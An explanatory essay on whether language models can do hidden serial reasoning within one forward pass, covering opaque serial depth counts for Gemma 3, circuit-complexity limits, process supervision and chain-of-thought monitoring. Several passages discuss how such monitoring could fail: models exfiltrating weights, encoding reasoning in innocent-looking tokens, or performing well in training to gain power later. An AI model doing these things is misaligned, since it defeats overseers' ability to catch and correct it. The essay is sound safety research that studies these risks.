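# Will language models come to do dangerous reasoning in a single forward pass?

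## One forward pass, and why supervising reasoning steps depends on its limits

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The strongest models now write out pages of working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers can train such a model by rewarding correct final results. They can also reward the individual written steps that a judge approves of, which is called step supervision or process supervision. Some researchers think rewarding steps is safer because the judge can see how the model reached its answer. But the judge can see this only if the model did its hard thinking in the written steps. The network also does a good deal of computation between one piece of text and the next, and that computation doesn't appear in the text.

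### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" stands for. A small feed-forward network then reworks each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This process, from input to next token, is a forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again.

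*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a sample architecture with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Within a layer, a very large number of multiplications run in parallel, but the layers must run in order because each one uses the previous layer's output. A network's serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, and it depends mostly on the number of layers.

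Information in this design moves up the stack of layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. Layer 21 at a later position can read what layer 20 computed at an earlier one, but layer 5 cannot. Information must be turned into a token to return to the bottom layer, and a choice among 151,936 tokens carries only about 17 bits.

So a longer answer does not by itself give the network a longer stretch of hidden sequential work. That stretch is called opaque serial depth, the longest chain of sequential operations between two points where the computation passes through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that when a model reasons in ordinary language, a whole run has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass.

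### Ten look-ups

An invented task illustrates the limit. Each line in a list of a hundred numbered lines contains the number of some earlier line, and the task is to start at line 96 and follow the references ten times. Line 96 points to 81, line 81 points to 74, and the references then lead through 60, 52, 43, 31, 22, 15 and 9 to line 4. Anyone doing the task has to read line 81 before they can know to look up line 74.

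Suppose that one layer can do one look-up and that the network has eight layers. A single pass gets as far as line 15 and runs out of layers. But if the model writes "15", the next pass has that number in its input and eight layers for the two remaining look-ups. Fabien Roger gives the general rule in *The Translucent Thoughts hypotheses and their implications*. One pass allows about as many serial steps as there are layers, and generating text multiplies that by the number of tokens. He concedes that most tokens contribute nothing useful. Even if only one in ten is useful, 4,000 generated tokens still allow 400 times as many serial steps as a single pass.

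In this example, though, the network needs to write only "15" and "4", so a judge of its steps would see two jumps and none of the eight lines they skip. A deeper network could write even less.

A cleverer method needs only five layers, so the task fits in one pass after all. In the first layer, every line can simultaneously look up the line it points to and record where two steps lead. The second layer extends this to four steps and the third to eight. The last two layers look up where eight steps lead from line 96, then where two steps lead from line 15. This method requires doing the work for all hundred lines, but transformers can do a lot of work in parallel. You therefore can't tell how many layers a task needs by counting the steps in the obvious method.

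Not every task has a shortcut like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, a computer can efficiently solve some problems step by step that no shallow circuit can solve, however much it does in parallel. One is a standard form of planning in which actions have uncertain results.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

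In the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each line of a model's mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model's solution uses x for the numerator, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and simplifies this to 5x = 6x − 14. Someone grading only the result would check whether the final answer is 14, and would give full marks to a solution with two algebra errors that cancelled out.

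The team collected 800,000 such labels and trained a reward model, an automatic grader, to predict them. When the grader had to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of a set of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it did so for 72.9% of problems, against 63.8% for a grader trained on results. Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the solution-writing model against either grader. They showed that step labels make better graders of mathematics, but did not test whether step rewards make safer models.

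Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for literature review, set out the safety case for supervising reasoning steps in *The spectrum* (2022). An AI business adviser might be rewarded for the money its advice brings in. As it gets more capable, it may find that corrupting the measurement is easier than giving good advice. An adviser that learns from a supervisor's judgement of each proposal, made before anyone knows how it turned out, has no outcome measure to corrupt. Ought called this "safety by construction". It also wanted to limit the amount of computation that nobody can read.

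In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Steven Byrnes points out that a written reasoning step looks like part of a process but is also the outcome of a black-box process that ran just before it. If the black box can form a plan, the written step can be an innocent-looking move in that plan, and the judge will reward it. Byrnes considers whether this problem might be avoided because a language model may not be able to do enough thinking in one forward pass to come up with anything dangerous. He is open-minded about this but not convinced.

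He also describes Holden Karnofsky's version of step supervision, now also called MONA, which doesn't need such a repair. The system thinks inside a sealed environment and proposes an action, and a judge grades the proposed action before anyone carries it out. Five hours of unreadable brainstorming would be acceptable. If models turn out to be able to do hard thinking in one pass, this version would be weakened much less than Ought's.

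According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks rewards only the outcome, not the individual steps. Labeling steps takes a lot of human effort, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) questions whether the statistical advantage of step labels over outcome rewards is fundamental.

### The readable-thinking argument

Byrnes's possible repair, written out in full, is the readable-thinking argument:

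1. Dangerous plans need long serial reasoning.
2. One forward pass cannot hold that much reasoning.
3. So the reasoning must appear in the text.
4. The text means what it says.
5. So a judge of the steps can catch the plan and withhold the reward.

The claim at issue here is number 2, the limit on a single pass. The others come in where they bear on it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known defence of that limit. They start from the harms they consider most severe, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, which probably take sophisticated planning. Planning needs working memory to hold intermediate results, and in a transformer any long enough serial chain of thinking has to use the written text as that memory. They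 expect people to be able to read the text by default, because the model learned its language from human writing. They call this combination of necessity and readability the externalized reasoning property.

They acknowledge that this guarantees little. Some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but the incriminating part might not. As models become able to do more complex reasoning in their activations, the numbers inside the network, fewer tasks will require them to write any reasoning down.

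Roger is more specific about where the limit lies. He guessed that language models would stay below 2,000 layers until 2030 and that an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps. His evidence for the second guess is mostly an analogy: a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and a person needs minutes to find a complex deceptive plan, which makes more than 100,000 steps. He also gave reasons why he might be wrong, among them new architectures with more internal steps and the possibility that a trained network uses its steps far better than a brain does. He put about 20% on his whole set of hypotheses, given human-level AI before 2030. (The set also included claims about what kind of system would get there first.)

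The claim that dangerous plans need long reasoning is also open to doubt. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect that some dangerous actions will not, especially once people routinely give AI systems high-stakes work. Roger describes a possible system so good at hacking that simple habits would be enough without long reasoning.

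Another claim is that the text means what it says. This doesn't require the text to describe the whole computation. According to Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, whenever a model carries out a misaligned action that requires reasoning, the incriminating reasoning must be in the text, in a form the monitor can read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) likewise accepts unwritten reasoning on tasks that are not dangerous.

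Even this weaker requirement can fail when the model needs its written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave four open models a hard medical diagnosis task and kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in those cases, but the text almost never mentioned it, so a judge of the steps would have had nothing to object to. Their explanation is that a model may need text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer within a single pass. They conjecture that text becomes reliable once a matter takes up many consecutive passes, so their result is evidence that a judge can miss a quick bias, but it leaves open whether a judge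 would miss a long plan.

Most of this research concerns monitoring, in which a reader flags suspicious text and the model does not learn from the verdict. The limit on a single pass applies equally to step supervision, since neither a monitor nor a judge can read what the model never wrote. Evidence that the text is faithful to the model's reasoning applies less well, because a judge's verdicts change the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They also think such training could plausibly make models reason more safely, and they want more research on the trade-off.

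### Ability, use and writing

People who argue about hidden reasoning often confuse what a model could do without writing, what it does without writing, and what it writes. The eight-layer network could do eight look-ups in a pass, but it might do only one per pass and write down each line number as it goes. Or it might use the five-layer shortcut to reach the answer without writing anything, then print the ten line numbers anyway. The printed text would be the same in both cases, but the network would need it to reach the answer only in the first.

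In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what models can do when prevented from writing any reasoning. They estimated each model's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves half the time under this restriction. They do not claim that the models hide reasoning in ordinary use, and they note that some write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

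The readable-thinking argument holds only if models are unable to do dangerous reasoning without writing it down. A habit of writing it down helps a monitor, but a change in training can end the habit. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a penalty on the length of the chain of thought, which might lead a model to skip important steps. Step supervision also acts on the writing, by rewarding text that the judge rates highly, and this doesn't stop the network from doing more reasoning within a forward pass.

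Researchers disagree about how long the limit on ability will last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that limited depth will keep hard reasoning in the text as long as developers use standard transformers. Others expect models to learn to do more within the same depth, and can cite measurements by Ward and colleagues. Still others think written reasoning will stop being informative for other reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026) list several in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*: the text can drift out of readable language, misrepresent the computation behind it, or come under the model's deliberate control.

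## The view that limited depth keeps hard thinking in the text

The most careful case for the limit on a single pass is a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They argue from the network's design that if a task needs more steps in a row than one pass allows, some of the reasoning has to go into the text, however the developers trained the model.

Counting layers is an imprecise way to measure how much sequential work one pass allows, because it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Networks rescale their vectors at several points, and each rescaling could count as its own layer or as part of the one next to it. Attention also involves more sequential work than a plain multiplication by weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore took their measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs.

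### Circuit depth

A circuit, in this sense, is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter at one end, each gate performs one simple operation on the numbers that reach it, and the results come out at the other end. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order. Someone who keeps a running total does them one after another, which gives a depth of seven. But the additions can also run in parallel, four at once, then two, then one, which gives a depth of three. Adding a million numbers this way takes 999,999 additions but has a depth of only 20. Depth therefore counts only work that has to wait for an earlier result.

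The circuit depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it, so it takes account of shortcuts such as the one that did ten look-ups in five layers. Programmers can arrange the same calculation in many ways without changing its circuit depth, which is one reason Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this measure.

The definition needs a limit on size, because a big enough table of ready-made answers can replace any calculation. Such a table grows exponentially with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore admit only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. For a network that computes the function f:

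Depth(f) = the minimum, over all admissible circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C.

### What complexity theorists have proved

Theorists usually fix the number of layers and ask what a transformer can do as its input gets longer. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved limits on what such a transformer can do in one pass and showed how far generating intermediate text relaxes those limits.

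If the network stores every number with a fixed number of bits, one pass can solve only problems in a class called AC0. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. No family of such circuits can tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

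If the number of bits instead grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to the class TC0, which adds gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Li and colleagues proved this for fixed-point numbers. They left open whether it holds for the floating-point numbers that real networks use, because rounding after every addition makes the result depend on the order of the additions.

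But a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens before its answer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The proof constructs a network in which each written token is the output of one gate. The network's position signal, which marks each token's place in the text, also holds the type of the next gate and the positions of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward part combines them, and the network writes the result as the next token. That token then enters the network at the first layer, so every layer is available again for the next step.

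A very short text doesn't help much, though. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the network stays inside AC0 or TC0, because a parallel circuit can try every possible short text at once and keep the one consistent with what the network would have written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly shows that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power on sequential problems. In theory, this helps a judge of reasoning steps, because a model that needs its text to get past these limits has to write a lot of it.

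The AC0 limit, the TC0 limit and the construction with T tokens are theorems. Theorists have also proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute everything that polynomial-size circuits can, so writing intermediate tokens provably makes fixed-precision transformers strictly more powerful. For transformers whose precision grows, the same conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 circuits have the same limitation.

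The standard example of a serial problem also rests on a conjecture. Given five objects and a long list of instructions for rearranging them, the task is to say whether they end up where they started. A transformer that writes about one token per instruction can do it. Li and colleagues showed that one pass cannot do it for lists of every length, provided that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The result about planning that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is conditional too.

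Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One of them, adding numbers modulo 7, is easy to do in parallel, and the other three probably aren't. Written steps give a network more to learn from, which could raise its score even if depth didn't matter. To control for this, they also trained networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to write them down and use them. On the three serial tasks, the networks that could write did far better than those that couldn't, especially when they had few layers. On a version of the rearrangement task, most networks that couldn't write scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. These were small networks that each learned one artificial task from scratch, so the experiment is better evidence for the theory than for claims about frontier models.

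### From a circuit to a count

To get from circuit depth to opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model's whole run as one large circuit in which the output of each pass feeds the next. They then mark the points that people can read, which for an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest stretch between marked points.

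They count an operation as one step if it combines two numbers, such as by adding, multiplying or taking the larger, or if it applies a function to a single number. Adding up n numbers therefore takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is infeasible in general, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code already describes one. Their algorithm starts from each readable point, traces every path back until it reaches an earlier readable point, and adds up the depth of the operations along the way. The largest total is the bound.

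The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to deal with, so it costs one step for the multiplication and one for the ReLU, which makes 2.
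- The second hidden layer costs one step for the multiplications, which all happen at once, two for adding up four products and one for the ReLU, which makes 4.
- The output costs one step for the multiplications and two for the sum, which makes 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps. The network performs 47 operations, so most of them run in parallel. If each hidden layer had eight neurons instead of four, the multiplications would increase from 24 to 80, but the depth would increase only from 9 to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more step.

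Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same for Gemma 3, a family of language models whose design Google has published. "1B" means roughly a billion parameters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, draft the calculations from the published code, then checked them by hand. They also wrote a calculator that computes a bound from a network's code in a few seconds.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by calculator |
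|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The calculator's count is about 28% higher because it misses simplifications. For example, when a network adds a constant to a sum of six products, the calculator counts a separate step for the constant, while a person notices that it fits as a seventh term in the same three rounds of addition.

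A figure like 4,490 steps can make a pass seem to hold more thinking than it does, because each step is only one small piece of arithmetic. Most layers of Gemma 3 1B take 169 steps each. The model's vectors have 1,152 numbers, so every sum across a vector takes 11 steps, and the seven such sums that a layer does in a row account for 77 of its 169 steps. Fabien Roger's guess of 2,000 serial steps allowed about one step per layer, which would give Gemma 3 1B 26 steps.

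For transformers in general, the depth is O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the length of the vectors. The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Doubling the length of the text or the vectors adds only a few steps per layer, and for Gemma 3 1B, doubling the text length adds eight steps in total. So a developer can make a model much bigger without making it much deeper. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times the parameters of the 1B model but 2.6 times the depth, and the calculator's results suggest that mixture-of-experts models are even shallower relative to their number of active parameters.

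The limit depends on the model passing tokens from one pass to the next. If it instead passed on internal vectors that nobody could read, the depths of the passes would add up. A thousand such passes through Gemma 3 1B would total about 4.5 million steps. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs, which feed hidden results back into the model.

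### Which text counts as readable

The count depends on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody has a precise definition of "readable." One test they propose is whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. They cite two studies in which models that needed a chain of thought struggled to evade a monitor while still doing the task. But they expect that developers could eventually train a model to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

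Brown-Cohen and colleagues also look at what the training rewarded. Text is probably readable if training pushed it to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, and other pressures, such as rewards for correct results, were weak. They think these rewards have shaped current models' reasoning less than human writing has, but that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change this.

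By that standard, step supervision looks rather good, because a judge who rewards the steps they approve of pushes the text to look good to a human reader. For a guarantee, though, the reward would have to depend only on what people understand the words to mean, and a judge who already knows whether the final answer was right would not meet that condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the condition to MONA, in which the evaluator approves a proposal without looking at its consequences. They treat the second approach as a reason to expect readable text but accept that it isn't a proof.

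Redwood Research turned this approach into a fixed set of rules, and calls the resulting measure NLS depth. (The letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated.) A token counts as a readable break if it meets three conditions, all about how the developers made the model:

1. The model learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand. Computer code and images qualify as well as prose.
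2. The developers have not added new kinds of output. A model that learns to think in invented symbols fails this condition, and so does one that passes its internal vectors along.
3. The developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer trains one network to turn a model's internal vectors into long passages of text and another to turn the text back into vectors. Every stage would then technically pass through words, but the words would only encode the vectors. Redwood also rules out training that sends corrections backwards through the tokens from later passes, as ordinary training does between layers, because these small adjustments would push the tokens towards whatever is useful to the next pass.

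The two groups sometimes disagree about whether a design is readable. For example, some researchers have let a model pass a blend of several likely tokens to its next step instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this readable because the training is unchanged, but Redwood would not, because the human text the model learned from contains no such blends.

A more important difference concerns rewards on the reasoning itself. Under Redwood's rules, a token that counts as readable still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the text ends up as gibberish. Ordinary reinforcement learning here includes penalties for long reasoning and rewards for reasoning that a judge likes. Redwood chose this rule so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it, but it means that NLS depth cannot be used to detect when step supervision has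 gone wrong. If step rewards taught a model to use a thousand harmless-looking tokens as a private code, its NLS depth would stay the same. If the test were a reader's questions instead, those tokens would fail it, and the opaque depth would be that of a thousand passes in a row.

Redwood considered adding a rule that the reasoning text must stay legible but leaned against it, because the rule would give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which might make it less honest. Redwood advises caution about any training on the chain of thought and suggests that companies consider avoiding it.

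### Three counts for one network

Redwood also counts steps differently, allowing a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers and replacing the polynomial limit on size with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates. It gets a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, which is less than half of DeepMind's hand count and about a third of what DeepMind's calculator gives.

| Part of Gemma 3 1B | DeepMind's hand count | Redwood's count |
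|---|---|---|
| 22 layers that attend to the last 512 tokens | 22 × 169 = 3,718 | 22 × 73 = 1,606 |
| 4 layers that attend to the whole text | 4 × 181 = 724 | 4 × 79 = 316 |
| Reading in the input and choosing the output | 48 | 32 |
| Total | 4,490 | 1,954 |

Most of the difference comes from the calculations that rescale the network's vectors. DeepMind's hand count puts them in sequence with everything else, and they take up 82 of the 169 steps in a typical layer. Redwood lets nearly all of this work run alongside other operations, so it adds only a few steps per layer. Redwood also merges operations. Multiplying two numbers by their weights, adding the products and applying a ReLU takes three steps in DeepMind's count but one in Redwood's, because the result is a function of two numbers. Gemma's internal numbers also have only 16 bits, so two fit into one 32-bit value and many sums finish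 a round earlier.

Neither total is the "real" depth, so two models' figures should be compared only if they come from the same group. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both in the same way. The Gemma figures suggest that this would work, since the 27B model is 2.60 times as deep as the 1B model by DeepMind's hand count and 2.59 times by its calculator.

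Ratios don't fix every problem with NLS depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high NLS depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that rescales a set of just 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. The procedure contains nothing that the model learned, so a dangerous plan can't take shape there. Redwood concedes that this is a flaw in its definition, but says a company could leave out such a calculation and justify this by disclosing very little, such as how much computing the procedure does and how many learned parameters it uses. Redwood also suggests that a better measure might give more weight to paths that involve more computation.

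### Does the argument hold?

All of these figures are upper bounds, and they can be far above the true depth. DeepMind's nine-step example turns one number into another, and once its weights are fixed, the graph of its output is a series of straight lines. DeepMind's rules allow a gate to compute such a function in one step, so the network's true circuit depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs to be reduced to one step this way, but nobody knows how much shallower than 1,954 the best circuit for Gemma 3 1B would be.

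An upper bound is the useful kind for safety. If Redwood's count is right, no training can make a network of that design do more than 1,954 of these steps in a row without producing a token. But to conclude that a dangerous plan must show up in the text, we also need to know that the plan takes more steps than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't estimate how many steps such a plan would take. A minimum would be very hard to prove, because the proof would have to rule out every shallow method, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists can rarely do that even for simple mathematical problems, so they rely on conjectures.

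The theorems don't fill this gap, because they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For example, if the conjecture is true, one pass can't follow lists of every length that give instructions for rearranging five objects. But a network can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, with one layer for each round. Fifteen suitable layers would be enough for 32,768 instructions, which is as many tokens as Gemma 3 1B can read. So although the problem is inherently serial in the theorist's sense, a 26-layer network like Gemma 3 1B could in principle handle the longest list that fits in its context window. Li and colleagues' small networks didn't learn any method like this, so what a network could do in principle may be a poor guide to what training finds.

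Brown-Cohen and colleagues also concede that a measure based on the best possible circuit may misjudge real networks, which are often very inefficient by comparison. Limiting the circuit's size rules out giant tables of answers, but other artificial circuits may still make a design look shallower than it is in practice. They suggest that a company that wants to base decisions on the measure have experts decide which circuits are reasonable.

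Redwood accepts that models can do some bad things without much hidden serial reasoning. It hopes this isn't true of more ambitious projects, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company, or performing well in training to gain power later. A network might consider many strategies for such a project in parallel, but Redwood thinks that at some point it would probably have to develop and revise one of them, and that this takes sequential steps.

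It seems plausible that limited depth keeps a model's thinking in the text when it has to invent a plan on the spot, but training can put the results of a great deal of sequential work into the weights. Redwood leaves training out of its count, since otherwise every model would have an enormous depth. It also notes that a shallow model might learn from a deeper one's outputs a skill it could never have worked out for itself, such as hiding messages in its written reasoning. A limit on depth applies to what the network computes during a pass, and using a trick can take far fewer steps than discovering it.

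Even where the text carries the reasoning, each token shows only the state of the work at that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a whole text at once and revises it in stages. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Ordinary chains of thought usually make the reasons clearer because they imitate the way people explain themselves. The depth calculation doesn't capture this difference, but a judge who rewards steps needs the explanation more than the intermediate results.

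The bound also doesn't change when a model gets better at using its layers. Redwood notes that a 2024 method for training a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside one pass leaves the depth unchanged. Testing models without a chain of thought would detect such an improvement. Redwood supports those tests too, but prefers depth as the main measure because developers can't know the test results before training and there is no agreed way to get a model's best performance without written reasoning.

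## The view that models will learn to do more within the same depth

A network's depth limits how many operations it can do in a row, but researchers who expect hidden reasoning to grow argue that models will keep learning to achieve more with the same layers. They can point to the no-CoT time horizon that Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured, which has roughly doubled every year. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, expect developers to start training for hidden reasoning on purpose, because answers without written reasoning cost less to produce and competitors can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the text.

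The simplest way for a network to use fewer layers is to memorize results instead of computing them. A network that computes 7 × 8 by adding eights needs several steps, but one that learned the product in training needs a single look-up.

A network can also switch from a serial method to a parallel one. Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions in a row, but a network that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, needs only ten layers.

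Search can also be done in fewer sequential steps. To find a factor of 91, a person might try 2, 3, 5 and then 7. A network can test all four at once in different parts of the same layer and keep the one that works.

Networks may also use more layers than they need. Suppose a 60-layer network uses 15 layers for each step of a task, so it can do four steps in a forward pass. If further training reduces this to ten layers per step, the same network can do six steps, with no change in its opaque serial depth.

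### Training the written steps away

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed how much more a small network can learn to do without any change to its design. They took GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model then five years old, and taught it to multiply by writing out all the working. For 12 × 34 the working is 48 + 360. The model writes digits in reverse order, which makes them easier to predict, so it produces 8 4 + 0 6 3 and then the answer, 8 0 4. They then removed the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model to produce the rest. They kept removing tokens from the front until the model had to go straight from the question to the answer.

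For nine-digit numbers the full working took 246 tokens, and after the last cut the model still got 99% of the products right. A copy trained only on questions and answers got 29% of four-digit products right and essentially no nine-digit ones. The successful model did use a separate pass for each digit of its 17- or 18-digit answers, but a judge looking at those digits would learn nothing about its method.

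*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reverse-engineers a model that learned this way and finds that the procedure teaches the network how digits far apart in the input affect each digit of the answer. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to learn these long-range connections. The copy therefore seems to have failed because of how it was trained, not because 12 layers were too few.

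The results on word problems are less impressive. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B got 38% right after training without any working, 51% after Deng and colleagues' procedure, and 68% when it could write out its working. Phi-3, a model about half the size, improved only from 28% to 31% with the procedure, and got 74% with written working. GPT-2 Small also failed to learn eleven-digit multiplication with all the working removed, although its accuracy stayed above 70% when Deng and colleagues removed only part of it. Because the procedure removes working from the beginning, a judge would then see only the end of the calculation.

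In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that a similar procedure works for one task, then tested it on a four-layer network. The network receives 30 bits and must determine whether 16 of them contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which 16. Earlier theorists had proved that the usual training methods can't learn this from a practical number of examples if the examples contain only questions and answers. Written steps make it learnable, because they give the result for each pair of bits, then for each group of four, and so on. Huang and colleagues removed one level of these steps at a time, and each layer learned to compute one level. By the end, the network got every test answer right with no written steps.

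They had built the parallel method into the network, though, by fixing in advance which layer would handle which level and restricting what each position could attend to. The network had to learn which bits to use, but it didn't have to learn to combine them in pairs.

Deng and colleagues point out that written steps teach the model a method during training and hold its intermediate results during use. A model may need the steps to learn the method but not to apply it. If a model writes out its reasoning early in training, that is therefore weak evidence that it will still need to later, especially if the developer also rewards short answers.

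Some later methods, such as *SIM-CoT* (2025), have the model work through a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. This adds depth that isn't visible in the text, so their results don't show what a model can do in one pass.

### Joining facts

To name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. Researchers call each look-up a hop. A correct answer doesn't prove the model made both hops, because the actress and the country may have appeared together in its training data often enough for it to guess. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

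Testing models on invented facts rules out such guesses. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then tested them on questions that combined those facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two made-up facts, but they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. So they had some ability to make two hops in their activations, but knowing both facts wasn't enough. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) links this ability to the data from the model's first, general round of training.

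Other researchers have looked inside the network to see where the second hop fails. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that a network often finds the linking fact, such as the year 1984, but its higher layers don't use it. Part of the reason may be that the second look-up happens too late in the network. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which the linking fact appeared in early layers and the second look-up happened in later ones. When Biran and colleagues copied the network's state from a later layer back into an earlier one, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right.

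That result is good evidence that networks waste depth, because the network had both facts and would have answered correctly if it had retrieved the first one sooner. But it also shows that depth limits today's models, since the fix was to run some of the layers a second time. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether models resolve the hops in order from earlier to later layers, so this account may be too simple.

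### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, contain nothing that helps with the question. Researchers insert them between the question and the answer to see whether the extra forward passes improve the answer.

Each filler token passes through every layer, so it gives the network another position at which to compute. With 100 filler tokens, a 60-layer network can compute at 101 positions after reading the question, instead of one. But these positions run in parallel, and a filler token, unlike a written reasoning step, carries no result back to the first layer. The longest chain of sequential computation is therefore still 60 layers.

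Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that blank filler tokens let a transformer compute more by serving as extra parallel scratch space. But a network of fixed depth with a polynomial number of filler tokens is still a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, so it stays within TC0, the limit theorists have found for a single pass. Filler tokens might let the network hold more partial sums or test more candidates at once, but they can't help with a computation that needs more steps in a row than the layers provide.

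Early experiments at Redwood Research, described in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found that filler tokens didn't help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against assuming that larger models would fail too. Small transformers could already learn to use filler, but only if their training included written steps that could run in parallel.

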